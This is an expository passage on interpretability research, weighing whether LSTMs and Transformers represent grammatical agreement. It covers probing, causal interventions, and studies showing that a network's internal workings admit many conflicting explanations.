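1. It carries information about the feature, which a probe can test.
2. The network uses that information, so removing it makes the network worse at the task.
3. It can be wrong. If researchers find the wrong value where the network makes an error, and correcting the value corrects the error, this condition has support.

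Millière's best example of the third condition comes from an LSTM. In 2018 Giulianelli and colleagues trained a probe to read grammatical number from the network's activations. Where the network chose the wrong verb form, they adjusted the activations slightly to move the probe's answer towards the right one, and the network's accuracy improved. The LSTM had encoded the wrong number and used it to choose the verb form.

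Which network has the representation depends on which sense one chooses:

| What "represent" requires | Transformers | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers where the listed heuristics fail | Mostly, for French participles and for subjects and verbs | Mostly for subjects and verbs, but not for participles |
| A state from which a probe can read the number | Yes, for both kinds of French agreement | Yes, in an English LSTM; untested for French participles |
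| A state that affects the choice of form | Yes, for subjects and verbs in English | Yes, for subjects and verbs in English; untested for French participles |

If accuracy is enough to show what a network represents, Li and colleagues are correct that the Transformer and the LSTM differ on participles. If a representation has to be an internal state that affects the network's choice of form, nobody has yet shown a difference, because nobody has run the necessary experiment on the French LSTM. Accuracy is enough for someone who only wants a network that writes grammatical French, but a claim about what the network represents needs more evidence.

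The table also doesn't show what a network's state represents. A state that stores whether the last noun was singular or plural would meet all three conditions without involving grammar. An abstract agreement rule needs a state that tracks the subject specifically or marks where clauses begin and end. There is some evidence of such states in both LSTMs and Transformers. In the English LSTM, for example, one unit stayed active from the subject to its verb, whatever came between them.

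For Transformers, Millière cites an experiment in which Ravfogel and colleagues changed BERT's internal record of which words were inside a relative clause. BERT's choice of verb form shifted as English grammar would predict. He also describes how Marks and colleagues traced agreement in a Transformer with 70 million parameters and found that fewer than 100 internal features explained much of its behaviour. Some features detected the subject's number, some detected the start of a phrase or clause after the subject, and others moved the number to the end of that phrase or clause, where the network needed it to choose the verb form. The features used for different kinds of intervening phrase or clause overlapped substantially, which suggests a fairly general rule.

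### Whether looking inside settles the matter

Evidence from inside a network can rule out some explanations that accuracy cannot. For example, a network that produced correct agreement by memorising word pairs should not need to pass the subject's grammatical number to a later word. But several accounts of how a network works internally may still fit the same measurements.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check almost exhaustively. The task was XOR, a function of two inputs whose output is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. There are several ways to compute it. One is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A". They worked as follows:

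1. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each until it computed XOR perfectly.
2. They cut out every possible subnetwork and ran it on its own. Of these, 85 still computed XOR perfectly.
3. For each of the 85, they listed the ways of reading its units as logic gates that fitted the units' activity. There were about 536 on average.
4. They also started from the other end, with two candidate algorithms, and searched for units whose values they could change with exactly the effects that the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, and both algorithms had some.

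By the field's usual standards, each of these readings is a perfect explanation, yet most of them are incompatible with one another. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 with the method that starts from subnetworks, and from 8 to 3,700 with the one that starts from algorithms. So even if a search finds the subject rule for agreement in a network, a search for some set of heuristics might also have succeeded.

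In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result about causal abstraction, a method that tests whether a network carries out a given algorithm. Researchers choose a map from each variable in the algorithm, such as "number of the subject", to some part of the network's activity. They then change the variable and the matching activity, and check whether the algorithm and the network still give the same answer. Most studies allow only linear maps, in which a variable corresponds to one or more directions in the activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues prove that if there is no limit on how complicated the map can be, any network matches any algorithm under reasonable assumptions. A match is then no evidence that the network carries out the algorithm, because the map can perform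 the computation that researchers credit to the network.

Probes raise a milder version of the same worry, since a powerful probe may learn the task itself. Millière describes a control in which researchers give the probe randomly shuffled labels. If the probe does just as well on those, it is memorising, and its success on the real labels is no evidence about the network.

The obvious response to the proof is to keep the maps simple. Boguraev and colleagues did so by changing activations along a single learned direction. A match found this way is informative only if networks store such information along directions, and the test does not establish that assumption. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because without the assumption there is no principled way to decide how complex the map may be.

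Among the replies Méloux and colleagues discuss to their own findings is that an explanation is good enough if it predicts a network's behavior and lets people change it, whether or not it is the only one. Suppose one interpretation of a Transformer contains the subject rule and another contains a long list of heuristics. If they predict different answers on a new sentence or after a new intervention, researchers can test them. If their predictions never differ, it is unclear why the choice between them would matter. Similarly, two formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results.

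Another reply is that XOR is a toy problem. Networks that computed several functions at once had fewer possible interpretations, at least up to four functions. A language model uses the same units for many tasks, so it may allow fewer rival explanations. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they still found 3,209 working subnetworks in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models needs to show why.

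They also suggest judging an explanation by several standards at once, and requiring a reason for every part of the network the explanation leaves out. In their experiments, looking for the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

Another reply is that even without a unique explanation, rival readings may agree on some points, and those points are safer than any single reading. Every correct reading of an XOR network has to use both inputs. Similarly, every reading of the French Transformer has to give *que* a larger part in participle agreement than in subject-verb agreement, because hiding that word hurt participle agreement much more. These conclusions are weaker than "the network has the grammar's rule", but they are about the network, not the researcher's choice of map.

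The choice of map matters especially when comparing two architectures. Suppose researchers looked for the object's number in the French LSTM and the French Transformer, and allowed only single directions. If the Transformer stored the number along one direction and the LSTM stored it in a more complicated form, they would find it only in the Transformer, which would look like a difference in grammatical knowledge. If they allowed any map, they could find it in both, even in a network that had learned nothing about participles.
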